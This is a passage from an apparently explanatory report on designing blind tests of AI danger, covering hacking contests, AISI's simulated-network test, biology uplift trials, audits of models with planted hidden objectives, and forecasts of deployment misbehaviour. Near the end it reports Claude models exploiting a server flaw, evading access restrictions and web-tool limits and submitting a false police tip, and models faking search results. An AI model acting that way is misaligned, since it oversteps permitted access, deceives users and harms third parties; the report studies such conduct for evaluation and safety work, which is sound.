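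Results from 2025 are already out of date. At BSidesSF in 2026, an AI system from Veria Labs solved all 52 problems and took first place among 688 teams, although Shapira notes that 16 teams tied on the maximum score. More human teams now use AI too. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box used AI agents. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, down from 26 hours two years earlier, but the problems and entrants had also changed.

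Hack The Box made a cleaner comparison in November 2025, when it gave AI-assisted and human-only teams the same 36 problems. Across all teams, the AI-assisted ones solved problems at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only ones. Among the top 5%, they solved them at 1.69 times the rate. One human-only team solved all 36, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

These contests avoid contamination better than a reused test, and they give entrants a strong incentive to do well. They are weak at keeping entries frozen, because people can usually change prompts, switch models or solve part of a problem themselves. A rank also depends on who else entered, while people making safety decisions need to know how many problems a named model solved under known conditions.

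### The UK institute's test of Astra

AISI came closer to this in a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) explains that the institute had planted no route into the network.

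| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the other conditions. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold in the network.

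| Part of the design | How far the test had it |
|---|---|
| Blind targets | Yes. The network was new, and without a planted route there was no prepared solution to leak. |
| Outside assessors | Yes. AISI built the network, ran the test, judged the results and published them. |
| Frozen entry | Partly. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI tightened the safeguards before launch. |
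| Competition between developers | No. All three models came from OpenAI. |
| Enough targets | No. There was one network. |

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. That bound does not apply to other networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some evidence from beyond this network. In the company's private test on real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so the improvement was not limited to Zero Energy.

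The setup error weakens any claim that the models can break in from outside. It probably does not explain the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which apparently had the same head start and still failed. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. That AISI disclosed the error counts in favour of outside assessors, but nobody else could inspect the network, so readers had to rely on the institute to notice the mistake.

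Despite these faults, the result was strong evidence for a safety decision. AISI concluded that it supported OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models had devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. If both Astra models had failed, the test would have been poor evidence that they were safe, because it used only one network and allowed no web access.

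### A workable contest

Organisers could build a contest from these pieces, but they would first have to decide whether to use flaws that maintainers have not yet fixed. CASP's experience is a reason not to. If targets leaked as often as in CASP's 2006 round, about one in 26, a contest with 299 unfixed flaws would have about a dozen leaks, and each could expose users to attack.

A safer design would be to close entries first and collect the flaws afterwards, as the K Prize did with programming problems. The organisers would wait until each flaw was fixed, then give the model the unrepaired version of the program on an isolated machine. They would never hold details of an unfixed flaw, so a leak could do little harm. To prevent cherry-picking, they would publish a list of programs and a minimum severity in advance, and use every flaw that qualified.

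The drawback is that collecting enough targets takes time. If 25 qualifying flaws in different programs appeared each month, a model that failed on all of the first month's targets would have an upper bound of 11.3% on its success rate. Lowering the bound to 1% would take a year without a success. Organisers could save time by including flaws reported between the end of training and the start of the contest, but they would then depend on the developer to report correctly when training ended.

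Each round would also need at least one new simulated network without a planted route. The organisers could keep its design secret, publish a hash of the design beforehand, and use the network only once.

The developer would enter the version it intended to release, with refusals removed, and an independent body would run it at several computing budgets. Outside elicitation teams could enter their own software to run on the same model, provided the organisers froze that software too. The organisers would need to take as much care over containment as over secrecy. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. A contest machine should have no internet connection, and someone independent of the developer should be able to stop the run.

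A computer would score each target at three levels: whether the model triggered the flaw, whether it took control of the program, and, on the networks, whether it reached the final goal. One successful attempt would be enough to count. People would still have to read the logs of successful runs in case the model had attacked the scoring system. An older model would run on every target to check how difficult the targets are, and the results would list each program separately.

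A model might also find a flaw that nobody had reported. The organisers would have to check whether the current version still had it and, if so, tell the maintainers the same day. They would count the discovery as a success but publish nothing about it until users had a fix.

### The PHP flaws as a test case

In October 2026, a leak about two flaws in PHP showed what could happen if a contest used unfixed targets. About 70% of websites whose server language is known run on PHP. Its maintainers had planned to announce the flaws and release the fixes together at 2pm GMT on 21 October. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a Hacker News user revealed the flaws' identifiers the day before. The post also listed the affected versions and said that attackers could take over a server. It gave the wrong release date and overstated the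 official severity score, but the NCSC and the EU's computer emergency team still issued emergency advisories. The EU team suggested that organisations unable to install the fix at once consider disconnecting their public-facing applications from the internet.

A contest that followed CASP's procedure exactly would have released much of this information itself. Entrants need to know which program and version to examine, and they would learn from a list of targets that each one contained a serious flaw. Organisers could hide the real target among programs with no reported flaw, but entrants would then also search those programs for live flaws.

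In the safer version, the PHP flaws would have become targets only after the fix. The forum post would not have spoiled them, because the models, already frozen, could not have looked it up. The public would still have been in danger after 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions. The organisers would therefore have had to lock away any working attack that a model produced.

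Someone tried to exploit the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says that Amazon recorded the attempt four days before the fixes, which was three days before the forum post. Whoever made the attempt had either found the flaws independently or learned of them earlier. If the same flaws had been in a contest, investigators would have had to consider every organiser and entrant as a possible source, even if all of them had kept the secret.

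The safer version still carries one risk that no rule can remove. A model examining an old version of PHP in September for another flaw might have found these two as well. The organisers would then have known about a serious unfixed flaw in software that runs most websites, and would have needed a secure way to reach PHP's maintainers within hours.

### From isolated targets to defended organisations

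A model that can solve single problems may still fail at a whole attack, which requires many steps in sequence. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks but completed the institute's earlier 32-step simulated network in only three of ten attempts. If each step succeeded independently 95% of the time, without retries, a model would complete all 32 steps 19% of the time, compared with 72% if each step succeeded 99% of the time. A small improvement on isolated problems can therefore produce a large improvement on complete attacks, although real agents can retry a failed step.

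Zero Energy tested complete attacks on a harder network, so the objection that models can only solve puzzles is now much weaker. It is still unclear whether they could stay hidden from a competent security team. The evidence from real attacks is mixed. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using cheap open models. The attackers' software was fast and thorough but noisy, which made it easy to detect, though the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier. None of the weaknesses it exploited was new, and standard precautions could have prevented nearly all the attacks.

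Success on an isolated target therefore overstates the danger to an organisation that watches its network closely and understates what weaker models can do to one that neglects basic security. A contest could measure the overstatement by having professional defenders guard the simulated network and recording how soon they noticed the model and whether they could remove it. Contests with live opponents already exist, though so far AI has mostly been on the defending side. In a 2026 student contest described in The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a team of up to 32 Anthropic agents defended a network with little human help and finished seventh of 11.

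## Biology and chemistry, where no direct test is permissible

Evaluators can confirm by computer that a model has broken into a machine, but they may not ask volunteers to build a biological or chemical weapon to see whether a model helps them. Premise 5 of the proposal requires a reference answer for danger, and here evaluators cannot get one for the harm itself. They instead measure something harmless and infer the danger from it.

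| What evaluators measure | What the inference assumes |
|---|---|
| A model's answers to expert questions | People can turn correct answers into laboratory work |
| A model's performance on harmless laboratory problems | Harmful work needs the same skills |
| Attack plans that volunteers write | Experts can tell on paper which plans would work |
| Volunteers' success with harmless materials in a real laboratory | Making a weapon is about as hard, and attackers resemble the volunteers |

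### Expert question sets

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is a private set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. OpenAI used an early version of it to test o3. SecureBio recommends the harder format, which gives credit only for finding every correct statement. Virologists scored about 22% in that format, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the leading models at about 52%. According to an article by Luca Righetti for METR (2026), o3 had beaten 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties by early 2025.

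A high score shows that a model can give the same advice as an expert. To use that advice, a novice has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the work by hand. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested the first two abilities. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the comparison group had only the internet.

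On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, which is better than the virologists scored. Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure appears to be an odds ratio, because accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The unaided scores were also close to what random guessing would produce, which is one in 16, or 6%, on a virology question with four statements, so the gain in percentage points is more informative than the ratio.

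The models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. In those cases, novices would have done better by copying the model's answers, so a trial with people can understate what a model offers to someone who knows how to use it.

The novices with models had no advantage on one long virology task, scoring 53% against 58% for the comparison group. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of the benefit of having a model. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks came from the models' help in finding information.

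The main account of the study's methods does not mention preregistering the analysis. It reports that a few participants found questions and answers from two of the public sets online. Private questions therefore guard against participants looking up answers, as well as against models having seen the questions in training.

### Harmless problems in place of harmful ones

Developers also test models on ordinary laboratory science. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes two other tests. In one, Sequitur Research asked the model to plan and check changes to three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. In the other, the model estimated whether experiments would support a hypothesis.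 This test used 21 results that seven academics had not yet published. The results were withheld much as protein structures are in CASP, but they concern harmless biology.

It is hard to establish that skill at a harmless task predicts skill at a harmful one. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose rating tasks on several dimensions to measure their similarity, then checking whether performance on a stand-in task predicts performance on similar tasks. Their example of an adequate result is an *R*² above 0.25, meaning that performance on the stand-in explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the other tasks.

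That is a weak standard for a safety decision, since up to three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. The check is still useful for rejecting bad stand-ins. If success at one harmless laboratory task does not predict success at another, there is little reason to think it predicts success at a harmful one. But researchers can validate a stand-in only against other tasks they are allowed to run, so they will always have to use judgement to decide whether it predicts success at a harmful task.

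### Plans that nobody carries out

Another approach is to have volunteers plan a hypothetical attack and ask experts whether the plan would work. The largest such study is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. It recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training, including 137 for chemistry and 139 for biology. Some had an unreleased frontier model from the start. Others started with only a search engine, and some of them later revised their plans with the model's help. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

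The researchers defined "material uplift" before collecting data. The model had to improve the plans by at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. It also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans.

By this definition, the model gave no material uplift in chemistry or biology, although the experts rated its instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemistry cases and 19% of the biology cases. The model did give material uplift for radiological weapons, so the method could detect a danger. After safeguards were added, the model was back below the limits in a repeat test.

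The definition makes a missed danger more likely, because a model that helped people write plans from scratch but not revise them would pass. In chemistry, the model improved the non-scientific parts of revised plans, but this did not count as material uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for more lenient corrections in such studies because strict ones can hide real risks.

A more basic limit is that the experts' scores are predictions. CASP can compare a predicted structure with a measured one, but nobody will find out whether the experts were right about these plans.

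The choice of comparison group can also decide the result. The AI company Reflection ran a small trial in which novices planned work on a single dangerous virus. It compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, a model that anyone can already download (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The result was not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. This comparison is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger. But if every developer compared its model only with the last one released, small increases could add up to a large one without any single trial causing concern.

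Few rules constrain these choices. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that the evaluation of advanced AI has "virtually no established standards of best practice". Researchers also define uplift differently. Some count any improvement in what people can do with a model, while others count only help with harmful tasks.

### Novices in a working laboratory

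*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that came closest to testing the real question. Active Site, a non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

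Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions to learn skills that resemble those needed to make a virus. They worked alone and received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
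| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. In the cell-growing task, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

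Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began, and the detailed analysis plan before learning who was in which group. Two couriers who played no part in the scoring mixed the samples from both groups, so the staff who measured them could not tell which group a sample came from. The researchers lowered the passing mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one side.

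The trial's main weakness was the low number of successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so reporting only that the groups did not differ significantly would offer little reassurance.

The confidence interval is more useful. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large an uplift would matter, then testing whether the data exclude it. Their example is a fivefold increase, which lies well outside the interval. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion applies only to novices, these tasks and the models of mid-2025, and it does not cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory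 or joining the separate tasks into one process.

### Forecasts made before the result

Active Site also asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions before the result was known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 77 people, including 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

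| Median forecast of success in all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Without these forecasts, anyone could have said afterwards that the result was obvious. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which gives a 95% interval that extends only to about 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. But the forecasters' medians also imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, and that is within the trial's interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the work is hard for novices than that models make no difference to them.

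Forecasters can also estimate how the results of a harmless trial relate to the risk of real harm. Before learning the trial's result, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among those who answered again after learning the result, the median fell to 0.2%. When they imagined a later trial in which models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median rose to 0.7%.

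These figures make the inference explicit, but they don't supply the missing reference answer. If no such outbreak happens in 2028, forecasts of 0.2% and 2% will both look right.

### What newer models change

For most of the trial, its strongest models were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. By December 2026, the developers had replaced these models several times.

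One explanation for the trial's result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words. Newer models might not help much with that. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found another cause by examining the DNA task, which begins with a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 participants with models passed this step but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench.

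The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 in 29) instead of 21% (12 in 56). The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

This makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models, though it does not show that a new trial would find a large uplift. The 29 people who planned correctly may have been more able or more careful than the rest, so better advice might not raise everyone to their success rate. SecureBio also has some interest in the conclusion, because it makes tests of what models know. After seeing the trial's result, but before this reanalysis, the forecasters expected only 7% of the group with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

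Developers' judgements have become more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with new kinds. Anthropic judged that the model did not belong in the higher category, which covers new kinds, because some of its weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable, which is generally available, has strong biology safeguards, and that biomedical researchers can apply for access to Mythos.

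### Caution, or a better test?

Researchers disagree about what to do once models beat experts on the question sets. Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, argues in the METR article that developers can no longer point to scores below expert level to help rule out a risk. Righetti wants them to build safeguards before a trial proves the need, since safeguards take months to develop. Zhang and colleagues go further, saying that governments and developers must either demonstrate that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or substantially strengthen the safeguards before wide release.

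*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) supports caution. It argues that inexperience offers little protection, because people can learn basic techniques in days or weeks and may not need expert judgement, which takes years to develop, to cause harm.

Hong and colleagues conclude that strong results on knowledge tests may overstate how much models help people in a laboratory. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, also describes an important gap between test results and practical help, but adds that models could still provide some uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues object that fixed question sets leave out the person using the model, whose behaviour may determine whether the advice is useful.

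The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which fits Jia and colleagues' view of basic techniques. But only one in 15 completed all three core tasks, so the whole sequence was hard to complete, at least within eight weeks.

The word "saturated" is also confusing here. The Virology Capabilities Test can still measure improvement, because a score of 52% leaves plenty of room above it, so the test isn't saturated in the usual sense. But it can no longer provide reassurance. Low scores were reassuring because a model that knew less than a virologist probably could not replace one as an adviser. Once a model knows more than a virologist, it may or may not be able to help a novice succeed.

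The critics are therefore right that a high score is weak evidence of danger, but it does remove a reason for confidence, as the advocates of caution argue. Since missing a danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, release decisions should give more weight to this loss of confidence until a better test resolves the question.

### How much of CASP's design carries over

Organisers can keep tasks sealed in biology as easily as elsewhere. They can also register an analysis plan, though making it public might reveal something dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes hold such plans in restricted archives and review the methods before data collection begins. Reed and colleagues found that none of the model reports they examined stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusions, and registration would help correct this.

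Outside judges are also practical. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the organisation received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct improvement over earlier models. It also found that an early version, with its outer safety filters off, rarely refused one kind of dangerous request. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused every such request in the test.

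The laboratory trial's independence from developers is less secure. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, which had to authorise publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The low success rates were welcome news for the industry, which is a good reason to value the trial's registration and blind scoring.

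Studies in biology and chemistry lack CASP's large supply of targets. The 153 people in the laboratory trial all attempted the same sequence of tasks, Reflection's trial covered one virus, and Amazon's study used one type of scenario for each kind of weapon. Recruiting more volunteers would make the estimates of uplift on those targets more precise, but could not show whether the targets represent the many other ways of doing harm.

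Testing more targets would be expensive. Righetti puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, and says the trial took four people more than a year. Adding another model is cheap once the participants are in place, but each new target requires designing and piloting new laboratory work. At the same price per trial, a small set of 20 targets would cost $38 million.

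## Blind tests of whether a model behaves safely

Tests of hacking or laboratory skill measure what a model can do. Developers also need to know what it tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful, such as whether it lies about its work or goes around a restriction instead of stopping. Researchers call these tendencies propensities, as in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026). A model may have a dangerous capability that it never uses unprompted, or it may cause harm with ordinary skills.

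### Why a tendency has no natural reference answer

One success proves that a model has a capability, but a tendency is a rate that depends on how people use the model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the long tasks it does as an agent and in 0.01% of ordinary chats. If agent tasks make up 1% of its work, its overall rate is about 0.02%. If they make up 20%, the same model's rate is about 0.21%, roughly ten times as high.

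Somebody also has to decide what counts as misbehaviour. More ability is normally better, but a tendency such as caution can be too weak or too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) deals with this by extending the standard statistical model of exam results. Each question has a suitable range for a tendency, and an AI model whose tendency falls outside that range will probably answer badly. For instance, an agent that manages somebody's savings should be more cautious than one that plays a game. The ranges make explicit what counts as misbehaviour, but people still have to set them by judgement because measurement can't show where they should lie.

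Organisers can supply a reference answer by planting a tendency in a model for others to find. Alternatively, a developer can forecast how often a model will misbehave and later check the forecast against the model's behaviour in real use.

### Planting a behaviour for auditors to find

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model. They trained it on documents about the errors of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then did whatever would score well with reward models according to the documents, including things its training had never rewarded.

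Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they examined the model's internal workings, tested it with unusual prompts and searched the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it didn't find the objective. Its limited access probably explains the failure, but because only one team worked under that limit, skill or luck could also explain the result.

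Anthropic later built an AI agent to do the auditing. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that the agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on a large enough scale to compare methods. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour they trained four versions of an open-weight model, using two ways of planting it and two ways of teaching the model not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of a run, and one correct guess counted as success.

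With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. When the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the target on documents describing it, the agent succeeded with this tool in more than 80% of runs. The tool helped much less when they had used example conversations instead, and hardly at all when those models had also had the stronger training against confession.

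Averages also hid differences between tools. When one tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from another auditing program, overall success fell to 30.9%. With the tool, the agent more often spotted a model that deferred too readily to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but less often spotted a concern for animal welfare (37 runs, down from 60). Two auditors with mediocre averages may therefore do well together if they detect different behaviors.

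### From planted behaviours to ordinary models

Auditing games measure how well auditors' methods find planted behaviours. They cannot establish whether an ordinary model is safe, because nobody knows what hidden behaviours, if any, an ordinary model has. Planted behaviours are also limited to those somebody has already imagined, and the training that creates them can leave traces that make them easier to find.

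Entrants in DARPA's contest found software flaws that nobody had planted, and engineers could confirm them by running the program. An auditor who suspects that a real model has a hidden tendency usually has no comparable way to confirm it. Anthropic's auditing agents found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, but the company had already described them in its model report.

Considerable doubt would remain even if a good auditor found nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor finds real behaviours as often as the best AuditBench set-up found planted ones, 58% of the time. If the auditor never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls only to 4.5% (0.042 / 0.942).

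False alarms happen, but AuditBench cannot measure them because every one of its models has a planted behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a warning to blind auditors that, under one set of prompts, a model with nothing planted still produces a made-up "goal". These goals tend to be generic and to change from one answer to the next. The auditor's instructions also tell it to commit to the most likely behaviour even when the evidence is weak. That suits a game in which a wrong guess does little harm, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to release a model.

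*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include clean models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two clean ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so this was an easy case. The sample was also tiny. An auditor who wrongly accused 77% of clean models would still clear both about one time in 20.

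A blind contest for auditors would need many models, some with a planted behaviour and some without, in proportions the auditors did not know. The organisers could publish a hash of the list of planted models beforehand. Like CASP, the contest would give entrants a reference answer and a reason to do their best.

### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

OpenAI has tried forecasting. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

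1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then fix the list of categories and the instructions for the AI grader that counts them.
4. Record the share of replies in each category as the forecast.
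5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare.

A model may act differently when it recognises a test, so real conversations are a better basis for a forecast than invented ones.

The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series, 20 categories of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations. Some categories concerned forbidden content, such as hate speech, and others conduct, such as deceiving users about tool use. For nine content categories, the researchers could compare the forecasts with OpenAI's older method, which tests each new model on prompts that made earlier ones misbehave.

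| Direction of change forecast correctly | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 comparisons | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |
| The 13 in which the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |

OpenAI emphasises the larger changes, which matter most, but nobody can tell before a release which changes will be large. Three of the older method's six failures on these larger changes concerned extremism, where it had given every model a score of zero and so forecast no change.

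Forecasts of the rates themselves were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that without them the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

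OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but the model was already in use when OpenAI made them.

The main hypothesis was that OpenAI's forecasts would beat the assumption that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. The results did not support this. The forecasts did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, partly because many rates had barely moved. They beat the older method on average (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because the team had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the results.

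The scoring rule rewards honesty. If *p* is the forecast rate and *q* the true one, the average penalty per reply is

−(*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. A developer that shades its forecast downwards can expect a worse score, whereas in a capability test it may gain from a low one. The rule is lenient towards underestimates, however. For calculator hacking, a forecast 21 times too high would have added about eight times as much to the penalty as OpenAI's forecast, which was 21 times too low. Safety decisions call for the opposite weighting.

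Rare events are harder to forecast. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in roughly 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies and found none. That search could reliably detect only behaviours more common than about one in 35,000 replies. Even that assumes the audit noticed everything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour just below that limit would occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

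Outsiders could make rough forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a related analysis, OpenAI found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But only the developer has the records that show whether a forecast was right. In this study, OpenAI made the forecasts, supplied the grader, measured the outcome and published the results. An independent assessor would need access to a random sample of real conversations, with users' privacy protected.

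### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes events that a forecast can easily miss. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

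While making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen someone who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and that it never reached detectives. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

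A forecast would have needed a category for this before it happened, and a grader that checked only for broken instructions might have missed it. The forecast would also have had to cover the company's own use of the model. OpenAI's main study covered only chat, not the coding agent, and excluded employees' conversations.

Agents are also hard to test because testers cannot let an unreleased model act on live websites. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of software tools in about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff. When that model had the original files and records of past responses, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the whole web is harder to imitate than company code. To forecast the false tip, the simulation would have had to include a convincing police form.

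The police incident took place on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. OpenAI's study measured real rates from 7 to 21 days after release. That window works for categories a grader already knows how to count, but for unexpected behaviour the developer would have to keep its records and score the forecast again months later.

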